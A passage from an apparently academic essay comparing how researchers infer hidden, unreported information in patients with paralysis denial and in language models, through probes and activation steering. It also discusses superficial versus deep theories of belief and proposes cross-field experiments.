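The abstention experiments are good evidence that the model uses the steered state. It is doubtful that the state is about errors, because it may represent willingness to answer, and a probe on the model's activity predicted errors only weakly. The entry for "more than one purpose" is "partly" because, in a later model, a direction taken from stated confidence also influenced abstention. But one of those two purposes is stating confidence, which makes the information less hidden.

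### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

The table reflects a difference in method. Researchers who study patients mostly measure behaviour and have to infer what caused it. They can often assume that the patient is using the hidden information, because a grip or a delay is already an effect on behaviour, but they can't easily tell what that information is about. Researchers who study models usually start from internal activity and can decode a great deal from it, but they need a further experiment to find out whether any of it affects what the model does.

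It is also easier to run controls on a model. Researchers can change one token and leave everything else the same, or ask the same question a thousand times without the model remembering earlier attempts, whereas a patient remembers the last tray. But we have long experience of inferring people's beliefs from their actions. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we share no evolutionary or cultural history with models that would help us interpret them in the same way.

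Which evidence seems stronger may depend on one's theory of belief. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) contrasts Schwitzgebel's "superficial" account, on which to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions, with "deep" accounts, on which it is to have whatever causes that pattern. On the superficial account, a patient's grip is direct evidence of part of a belief, and a probe matters only if it predicts what the model will do. On a deep account, the probe may have found the belief itself, while the grip is only an effect that could have several causes.

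Researchers in each field could use the other's method. They could record brain activity while patients who deny their paralysis try to move the arm, look for a response to the failed movement, and test whether it predicts how each patient later grips a tray. With a language model, they could steer its activations along a direction chosen only because it separates right answers from wrong ones, then test whether the model more often declines to answer, checks its work and asks for help, even when nobody has asked how confident it is.
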